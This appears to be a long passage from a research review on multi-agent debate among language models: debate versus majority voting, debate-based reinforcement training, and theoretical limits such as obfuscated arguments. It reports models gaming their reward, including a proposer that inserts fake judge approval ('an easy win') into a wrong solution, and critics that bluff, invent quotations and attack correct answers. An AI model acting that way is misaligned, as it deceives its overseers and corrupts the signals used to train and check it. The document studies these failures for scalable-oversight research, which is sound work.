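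The table shows the reported accuracy in percent. The biography task scores how well short biographies of computer scientists match known facts.

| Task | One answer | Vote of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| General academic questions | 63.9 | – | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | – | 73.8 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | – | 45.2 |

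Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote cannot do. In other cases, the copies settled on a wrong answer and confidently said it was correct.

The comparison with voting gave discussion an advantage, because the vote counted three answers while each copy in a discussion wrote at least two. The four-point lead in grade-school mathematics could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 problems. There was no vote on the academic questions, although their multiple-choice answers would have been easy to count.

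### What a vote achieves without discussion

Voting over several independent answers from one model goes by the name *self-consistency*. Suppose a model gives three independent answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the vote is right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 points more than a single answer, and no model has read another's work.

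As with panels of judges, the gain from voting shrinks if the answers tend to be wrong together. A model that gives the same answer every time, and is right on 70% of questions, gains nothing from a vote among three of its answers. If the three answers are identical on half of the questions and independent on the other half, with 70% accuracy on both halves, the vote is right 74.2% of the time.

Models can become more accurate after a discussion even if their arguments had no effect. Suppose three copies of a model, each 70% accurate, read one another's answers, ignore the arguments and switch to the majority answer. Each copy's accuracy rises to 78.4%, but a majority vote on their first answers would have given the same result.

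### Comparisons at equal cost

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared discussion with voting early on. Discussion among three copies of a model did slightly better than a vote over three answers, but significantly worse than a vote over as many answers as the discussion had produced.

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared the accuracy and cost of several methods on seven sets of questions, mostly with GPT-3.5. No method did best on all seven. On medical questions, when the researchers chose each method's settings using other medical datasets, voting and a related method called Medprompt did best. Medprompt shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and combines several answers.

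Smit and colleagues also found that discussion is very sensitive to its settings. In one method, a copy of the model called the "devil" has to disagree with the first answer, even if that answer is right. This was the worst method on a medical exam until they told the devil to agree 90% of the time, which made it the best. But they had chosen the 90% using a subset of the same exam's questions, and at that setting the devil argues little. On arithmetic problems designed to trick the reader, more disagreement worked better, so someone with a new kind of question wouldn't know which setting to use.

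Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. On seven benchmarks, a single answer from the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time on average. Five copies reached 73.8% with the best of nine discussion set-ups, and 76.9% by voting on their first answers, which also took less computation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% with a single answer, about 70% with the best discussion set-up and 72.4% with voting. With GPT-4, discussion and voting scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four benchmarks tested.

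With Qwen, nearly all of voting's lead over that discussion set-up came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the discussion set-up 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest comparison and tested 23 open models. Three copies of each model wrote answers in all three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

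| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer wherever there was room to improve. It tied with the vote on three tasks and lost on the fourth, while processing 3.4 times as many tokens because each copy reread the others' answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then barely changed through the fifth round.

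Discussion also did no better than voting when the teams combined different models. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion scored about one point less than a vote over the same models' answers. Four-model teams scored about the same with either method.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that discussion among models beat a single model with a long chain of reasoning, by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics and 9.9 points for another small model. But voting gave the same advantage, and it scored within a point of discussion when both used the same number of tokens.

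Small technical faults can decide these comparisons. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers from Qwen's text the way Du and colleagues had, discussion beat voting on grade-school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the model to mark its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, a fault hurt discussion instead, because long discussions filled up the space some models had for text, and those models returned nothing and scored zero. Discussion seemed to trail voting by 1.8 points, but the gap disappeared once the models had enough room.

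### Why discussion alone may not help

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that a model keeps a tally of points for each possible answer, and picks answers in proportion to their points. A copy with 10 points, 7 of them on the right answer, is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. If the other copies are just like it, 3.5 of the five answers will be right on average, so its expected accuracy afterwards is

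(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 70%

The copy may move towards the truth or away from it in any one discussion, but on average it stays where it was. Mathematicians call this a *martingale*. This holds whenever the answers a copy reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own.

The final vote can get worse even if each copy's average accuracy stays the same. Copies that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows one way this happens. In one experiment, the share of questions on which at least one copy had the right answer fell from 93% to 91% during the discussion, but rose to 94% when the copies reviewed their own work separately.

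The prediction fits the data only roughly. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' Qwen copies changed by about a point or less on four benchmarks, but fell by 4 to 9 points on arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and formal logic.

An obvious objection is that the copies in this theory only count answers and never weigh the arguments, which is what a discussion is for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this missing step. After reading the others, each copy also adds points based on its own criticism of what it read. Its expected accuracy becomes

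p + δ / (S + C)

Here *p* is its accuracy before the round, *S* is its total points, and *C* is the number of points it adds during the round. The important term is *δ*, which is how many more points its criticism gives the right answer than its existing belief would have.

Suppose the copy above adds five points for criticism and five for the answers. If the criticism only reflected the copy's existing belief, 3.5 of its five points would go to the right answer. If 4.5 do, *δ* is 1 and accuracy rises to 0.7 + 1/20 = 75%. If bad criticism sways the copy more than good criticism, *δ* is negative and discussion lowers its accuracy. Later rounds add less because *S* keeps growing.

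Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias toward correct answers could help by using the answer key to stop any copy of the model from abandoning a correct answer. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% without this intervention. Because an answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried having copies keep or adopt the majority's answer. Accuracy then reached 76.3% after two rounds, slightly below the 76.9% from voting alone.

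Real models do seem to favor correct criticism a little. Ferreira and colleagues found that copies switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But some of those corrections may just be copies following the majority, and a vote gives the same benefit without any discussion.

Newer models may also rarely change their answers during discussion. Qian had groups of models, some of which included versions of GPT-5.6, discuss political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much the models said they agreed, but over 90% of their final choices were the same as their initial ones. These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their choices. But a group whose members keep their first answers can't do better than a vote on those answers.

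### Training models to use criticism

If the problem is that models don't weigh criticism well enough, training might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. In the more successful version of their method, they showed the model one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then asked for a final answer. They rewarded correct answers both in the first attempts and after the comparison.

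The experiments used three small models and four sets of competition problems. Five copies of a model answered each problem, then discussed it for one round. After ordinary training on the same problems, the largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 54.2% when the copies voted on their first answers and 53.6% after discussion. After the new training, it scored 56.7% on the first vote and 61.6% after discussion. For a model half that size, the new training raised the gain from discussion from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

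This is the best evidence that models can learn to benefit from discussion, but the comparison is unequal because the discussion produced ten answers and the vote only five. The paper also reports other votes by the same trained model, with 32 answers per problem on three of the test sets and four on the other. These votes averaged 65.0% and beat discussion on all four sets. On the set with four answers, the vote beat discussion by 0.2 points with fewer than half as many answers. On the other three, it used about three times as many answers as discussion, so a vote of ten might have done better or worse than discussion.

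Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained some copies to answer and others to criticize. A critic's reward depended on how many of the first answers were right:

Critic's advantage = 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of first answers that were right) + a bonus or penalty for length

If one first answer in three was right, a critic that answers correctly earns 2 × (1 − 1/3), or about 1.33, before the adjustment for length. If all three were right, it earns nothing for agreeing. The critic therefore learns most from problems the others got wrong. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 41.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That figure averages the critics' individual answers, so we can't tell from it whether they would beat a vote.

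Both methods need problems with known answers, because correctness determines the reward. They can't directly train a model on the questions that judged debate is meant for.

### Discuss or vote?

Discussion usually beats a single answer, at least for models that make a fair number of mistakes. Nobody has shown that it reliably beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute, and the vote is simpler to run. Training may change this, but to find out, someone would have to compare a trained group with a vote by the same model using equal compute.

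Discussion may be more useful if held only on some questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion beat voting only slightly on average because many wins and losses canceled out. Predicting the wins would make it possible to do much better than either method. However, the statistics of a first vote identified questions on which discussion was harmless, not those on which it helped.

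Other designs may also work better. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most researchers use much the same design by convention, in which every model reads every answer word for word before a final vote. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that models mislead one another when they compete and drop useful objections when they seek consensus. Their collaborative version was better at finding errors than the competitive and consensus-seeking versions.

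The evidence so far is discouraging for discussion of long texts, where it might seem most useful because no two answers match and there are no votes to count. When Choi and colleagues had models discuss their summaries of news articles, the quality scores barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task from 2023 and found that 55.6% of the checkable claims were correct after discussion, compared with 54.6% for a single biography and 64.6% for nine independent ones pooled together. Part of the pooled biographies' advantage may come from the pooling method.

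## Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but few teams have trained language models this way. In the largest experiment so far, an opponent kept a model's answers from getting worse as the model learned to please a weak judge. It is less clear whether the opponent did this by finding mistakes.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning for debate, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above average and less likely to write responses like the others.

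In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues had a judge model give eight separate verdicts on each debate between a proposer and a critic. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic got the rest. Suppose the proposer writes four solutions to a problem and wins eight, six, two and none of the verdicts. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.5. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the first two, which scored above average, and less likely to write ones like the other two. The rewards don't depend on the correct answer, so a wrong solution that fools the judge gets the same reward as a right one.

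In self-play, one model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. For every practice debate, Kenton and colleagues' software picked one turn at random. The model wrote the earlier turns once, then wrote several versions of the chosen turn and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. In a debate with one solution and one critique, about half the examples therefore taught the model to solve problems and half taught it to criticize solutions. As its criticism improves, some solutions that used to win start to lose, so the model has to write solutions that better withstand criticism.

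### Why the judge's accuracy matters less

When the debating models are not being trained, researchers usually measure whether the judge reached the right verdict. But if developers train the models and afterwards use only the proposer's first answer, the most important measure is how often that answer is right on new problems.

These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are right, and that a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 24 right solutions and rejects 18 wrong ones, so only 42 of its 100 verdicts are correct. But right solutions still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favors them. Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

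The judge's accuracy can still serve as an early warning, because training no longer favors correct answers once wrong solutions earn as much reward as right ones.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 at Anthropic to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other side's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward came from how strongly the judge preferred one answer:

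Reward for debater A = ln(judge's probability for A / judge's probability for B)

If the judge gave A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance, A earned ln 4, or about 1.39, and B lost the same amount.

Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on debates labelled with the correct answers, which raised its accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% even after training on the same answers, so the first judge had got better at evaluating debates.

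However, the judge's accuracy was not clearly linked to the debaters' strength. The improvement came from training the judge with correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle.

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found such a link in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same kind of hidden story and a small debater, Llama 3 8B. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier human verdicts and then left it unchanged. Before that training, it sided with lone consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

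The debater first learned to imitate debates by humans and GPT-4. Then, at each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Each speech's reward, *r*, was the average confidence that the judge ended up having in that side. The researchers converted the two rewards into a target:

Chance of preferring speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge was 70% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other, the target was about 80%. The model therefore learned more from large differences in confidence than from small ones.

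Against an average opponent from the same training run, the debater won 31% of debates before this stage of training and 67% after it. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although neither side's training used correct answers to the debated questions. Training a lone consultant the same way made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy. These are the judge's average accuracies over the course of training:

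| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point lead over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. The debaters' replies to each other could account for at most 2 of those points, and the researchers found little evidence that the replies influenced the judge.

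Having an opponent seemed to affect what the model learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' decline was barely statistically significant. The debaters' skills also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge, and their win rates with it had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the trained judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

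### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the answers, so training couldn't improve them. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer write its own answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both proposer and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students.

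The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that but soon overtook it. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the solution and a short critique. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the official answers replaced the judge. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the official answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This figure is rough because it comes from four training runs with a critic, three without one and only one with the official answers, and an error of half a point in any of these accuracies would change it noticeably.

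Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed near that level. The researchers could find the peak in each run only because they had the official answers. A team without an answer key would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop, so it would probably train the model well past its peak accuracy. The practical benefit of the critic could therefore be much larger than two points.

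The team could watch accuracy on similar problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy began to fall. That would work only if the model started to fool the judge at about the same time on both kinds of problem.

The researchers also checked whether the proposer and critic had stabilized or were cycling, with each relearning old strategies to counter the other's new ones. They matched the proposer from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages, and vice versa. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

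### What the model learned without an opponent

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its solution. It added comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

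One of these solutions was to the following problem. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in that order, and a secretary sometimes takes the top letter and types it. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and counted 2⁷ = 128 possible orders, since each of letters 1 to 7 was either still on the pile or not. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, so the correct total is 704. The proposer nevertheless wrote in its solution that the critic had found no flaws and that the judge could follow every step, and called the problem an "easy win". The judge repeated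 the argument and accepted it.

Tricks like this work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on many others.

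### Why critiques needed a word limit

With a critic present, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts. The critic also found real mistakes. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. It treated the numbers as the solutions of a cubic equation, but checked a condition that is necessary, not sufficient, for three real solutions. The judge ruled against the proposer after the critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that the equation has only one real solution at the claimed minimum, so no such three numbers exist.

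But the critic also learned to complain about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real. Early in training, it often admitted that a solution was correct. Because it was rewarded for winning, it later rarely did so, even when prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions.

In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. If the judge rejects every solution, they all earn zero reward, and the proposer can't learn which ones were better. The critic also has an advantage in this format because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution.

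Limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words kept training stable in each case, with no limit on the critic's private reasoning. But some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that prevents bluster may also keep the judge from seeing them.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players, which seriously qualifies their result. A team can easily notice a critic that wins every debate, even without an answer key, but would have more trouble noticing one that misleads the judge only on difficult problems.

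### When the judge or the debaters are worse

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic responded by making up quotations and accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer answer the critique made the judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

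The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to checking mathematical details. With the normal judge, an extra round made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals added little with fixed models, but they didn't take this as evidence about training.

In another test, the prompt instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. It seems to have been easier for the model to ignore the instruction and solve the problem than to keep deceiving the judge.

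This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about dishonest models. A sentence in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training. Two copies with a shared goal might also cooperate to fool the judge, and debate can't give an accurate signal unless both sides are trying to win.

The researchers also tested whether the critic had information that it failed to convey to the judge. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, as determined by the official answers, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. Better critics alone may therefore not close the rest of the gap.

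### Better answers despite worse verdicts

A smaller experiment from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a more troubling result. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems from MATH, an older mathematics test, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the proposer replied and the critic spoke again.

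The proposer's answers improved in both versions, ending up more accurate than with a lone proposer but less accurate than with the official answers as the reward. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The critic had learned to use strong language to call every solution incomplete or unproved. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then called the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. With that judge, debate had no clear advantage over training without a critic, probably because the judge could already recognize almost every correct answer.

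This matches the earlier example, where the judge's verdicts are mostly wrong but right solutions still earn more than wrong ones. It is uncertain how long this could last. If the critic got good enough to have every solution rejected, the proposer would have nothing left to learn from. The published comparison is also based on one run of each kind, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the lone proposer's prompts.

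Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them. They believe this led the other team to handicap it by limiting each response, including its reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn as a proposer and as a critic, and could reason at length.

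Differences in the rules and the judge probably mattered too. A critique of several hundred words leaves much more room for bluster than one of 150 words, and Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge. The other team partly blamed letting the critic speak last, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge stayed fairly reliable.

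In both experiments, the critic received more reward for winning than for being fair, and learned to attack correct solutions. The other team suggests penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such fixes would keep working or whether the critic would find another way to win unfairly.

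### Testing the rules without training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to estimate the effect of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals described earlier, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model read each exchange and then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

Suppose we draw *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keep the one that the judge scores highest. If *k* is a solution's position counting up from the lowest score, the chance that we end up with it is

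(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw scores higher than this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw scores lower. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw, and a solution in the middle has almost no chance. Raising *n* therefore simulates a proposer trained more heavily to please the judge, and the researchers can calculate the effect without new samples.

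They did the same for the critic, but favored the critiques that lowered the judge's score most. They worked backwards, first finding how well each solution survived strong criticism and then favoring those that survived best. This let them strengthen each side separately and see how often the favored solutions were right.

Sonnet answered each of the 28 questions in the main test correctly on at most 60% of attempts. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate on some tasks, but raised accuracy by about 20 points on the ARC puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs.

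But making the critic stronger brought no detectable further gain. Averaging the judge's scores over all the critiques of a solution worked about as well as giving extra weight to the most damaging ones.

The results behind the average varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting for damaging critiques made the result worse.

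One of the successful critiques is less impressive on inspection. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the simplest star with two arms, a walker starts at the center and reaches one tip on the first step. Each trip back to the center and out again takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other tip, so getting there takes four more steps on average. The correct answer is therefore five, but the program's formula gives six.

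A weak critic also calculated six and concluded that the program was right in this case. A strong critic chose the same star, calculated four and said the program was wrong. The judge's confidence in the program was 59% after the weak critique and 0% after the strong one. The program did fail on this case, so the verdict was correct, but the strong critic had made a mistake of its own, which the judge evidently didn't catch.

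In a follow-up comment on the study, a researcher separated the effect of averaging over many critiques from the effect of choosing the most damaging ones. Averaging helped a lot, while choosing added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Several critiques of the same solution may therefore help mainly by evening out the judge's errors.

The finding that stronger critics didn't help is tentative, since the test was too noisy to detect small gains. Best-of-N sampling also only chooses among responses the model already gives to each question, so it can't show a model gradually learning a trick that works on every question, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained alongside the proposer worked no better than no critic. An untrained critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past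 it.

Wu (2026), in *RLAC*, also found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones for factual writing and computer code. But RLAC separately checks whether the critic's objection is correct, so the critic gets no reward for bluffing. When the reward depends only on persuading a judge, training can make a critic better at bluffing as well as at finding errors.

### When the judge trains too

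An August 2026 update of the 2018 digit game suggests that some of debate's benefit comes from using an untrained judge. The judge was again a simple image classifier, and it saw four of the 36 squares in each picture. In consultancy, one player named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of them. The players searched for the best moves instead of learning them. As in training with a proposer, the main measure was how often the first player named the right category.

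The researchers started with a judge trained only on random squares. As the consultant searched harder for squares that would convince this judge, the judge's accuracy in naming the right category fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures. Debate mostly prevented this. With players at full strength, the judge's accuracy was about 5 to 23 points higher in debate than in consultancy.

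But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than a simpler method, which averaged the judge's opinion over random choices of squares. The opponent had stopped the first player from finding rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge, but had added little information about the picture.

The researchers then trained judges on the games themselves, with the correct category as feedback, so that each judge got used to evidence chosen to persuade it. When the judge could also see the first player's claim, debate's advantage almost disappeared. On handwritten digits, the first player was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in the best version of debate. On altered pictures of clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%.

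These judges had learned mostly to accept the first player's claim, while penalizing lies that the squares exposed. Hiding which player revealed each square had little effect on them.

The game leaves out much of what makes debate promising. Its players can't explain anything, so they can't do any of the judge's reasoning for it. When the researchers let players attach a one-bit message to each square as a very simple kind of argument, accuracy hardly changed. Random squares are also unusually informative about a picture, whereas a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about the book.

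Training the judge isn't always possible either, because it requires correct answers. Developers could train a judge on questions people can answer and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. The game doesn't test whether it does, but it shows that a comparison with an untrained judge can make debate look more useful than it would be with a better judge.

### Finding mistakes or slowing the hacking

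A critic can improve training by showing the judge mistakes it would have missed, as Irving and colleagues hoped. It can also improve training by making the judge harder to fool in general, which gives the proposer more time to learn mathematics before it learns to cheat.

The higher peak in Kenton and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations. They suspect it was higher because the judge stayed reliable for longer, but they say they don't know why. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones mostly held steady, whereas we might expect it to improve if the critic were revealing more and more hidden mistakes. Steady performance could still reflect better criticism, since the mistakes in a better model's solutions are probably harder to find.

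So far, the evidence that opponents limit judge hacking is stronger than the evidence that they catch much that the judge would miss. Opponents do find some real mistakes, such as the one about the cubic equation. But in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, replies to the other side hardly mattered, and Arcadia Alignment couldn't detect a benefit from stronger critics.

Slowing judge hacking would be valuable even if critics did nothing else, but methods that take fewer resources might slow it just as well. Developers could average more of the judge's verdicts, retrain the judge during the run or limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Kenton and colleagues tried having the judge compare two solutions and the proposer write in short numbered steps. Both worked worse than the ordinary judge without a critic. They expect that as models improve, debate will hold up better than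 methods such as retraining the judge, because the critic improves along with the proposer. They didn't test debate against those methods.

To separate the two explanations, one could replace each critique in a training run with an equally harsh one that makes no specific objection. If the proposer's answers stayed just as accurate, the pressure of the criticism would matter more than its content.

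Testing whether debate training works will be harder for tasks such as open-ended research, which have no answer key against which to measure a decline. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on such tasks and checking the results with a more powerful judge that was not used in training. The check would depend on that judge's accuracy, and some of the arguments that mislead the training judge might mislead it too.

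## Arguments that the other side cannot refute in time

Many of the failures described so far happened because debaters missed something or judges were easy to fool. Better models and training may fix some of them. But a false argument can also win because its flaw is too hard for either debater to find, however well they argue. Most of what we know about such arguments comes from mathematics and debates between people.

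### What perfect debaters could establish

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A computation counts as quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For problems in the class NP, a quick check can confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if the grid is huge and was hard to fill in. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably much larger. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly.

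Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. If Alice offers evidence and nobody replies, the judge can settle problems in NP. Once Bob may reply, Alice's evidence has to survive every reply he could make. With more turns, Alice's claim is true if

*there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice such that, for every further reply by Bob, … the judge sides with Alice.*

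A standard theorem shows that any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a manageable number of turns. If Alice plays perfectly, she wins exactly when her claim is true.

Counting prime numbers shows how taking turns saves the judge work. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. A judge working alone would have to test about a million numbers. In the debate, Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so to reach her total she has to give a false count for at least one half. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After 20 steps, one number is left, and Alice is making a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge has checked 20 additions and tested one number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count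 to pick.

But Bob has to know which half is false. For numbers below 2²⁰, any laptop can count the primes for him. For numbers up to 2⁴⁰⁰, the debate would still take only 400 steps, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2²⁰⁰ operations, far more than any computer could perform. Perfect play assumes that the debaters can do such calculations anyway and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

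### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2019, a team at OpenAI started testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the team took questions from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The debaters understood the physics well, but the questions confused the judges. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes.

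Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and pretended not to understand them. The team then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, but dishonest debaters exploited vague wording, deciding later what they had meant. To stop this, the team introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so a dishonest debater has to settle on one meaning in advance or risk a contradiction. Since people can't be copied, the team used approximations such as pairs of debaters. In theory, cross-examination lets perfect debaters settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

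The team could not solve the next problem. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both may know that the conclusion is false.

Consider an argument with 100 independent steps, all of which have to hold, and suppose that each is 99% likely to be right. The chance that they all hold is

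0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the argument probably fails somewhere, but the honest debater can't tell the judge where, only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. Any single step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

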